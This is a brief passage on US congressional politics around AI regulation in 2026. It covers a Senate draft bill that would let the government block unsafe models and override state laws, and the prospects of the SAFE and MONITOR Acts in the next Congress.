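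In September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus in Congress and a president still opposed to regulation. Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but would also override state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Companies may eventually accept a federal power to block models in return for relief from state rules.

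The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then will lapse. Democrats will control the next Congress, according to Hashim and colleagues, so the sponsors of the SAFE and MONITOR Acts will be in a better position when they reintroduce the bills. The bills would still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Maloy is so far the only Republican backing any of the three newest bills.
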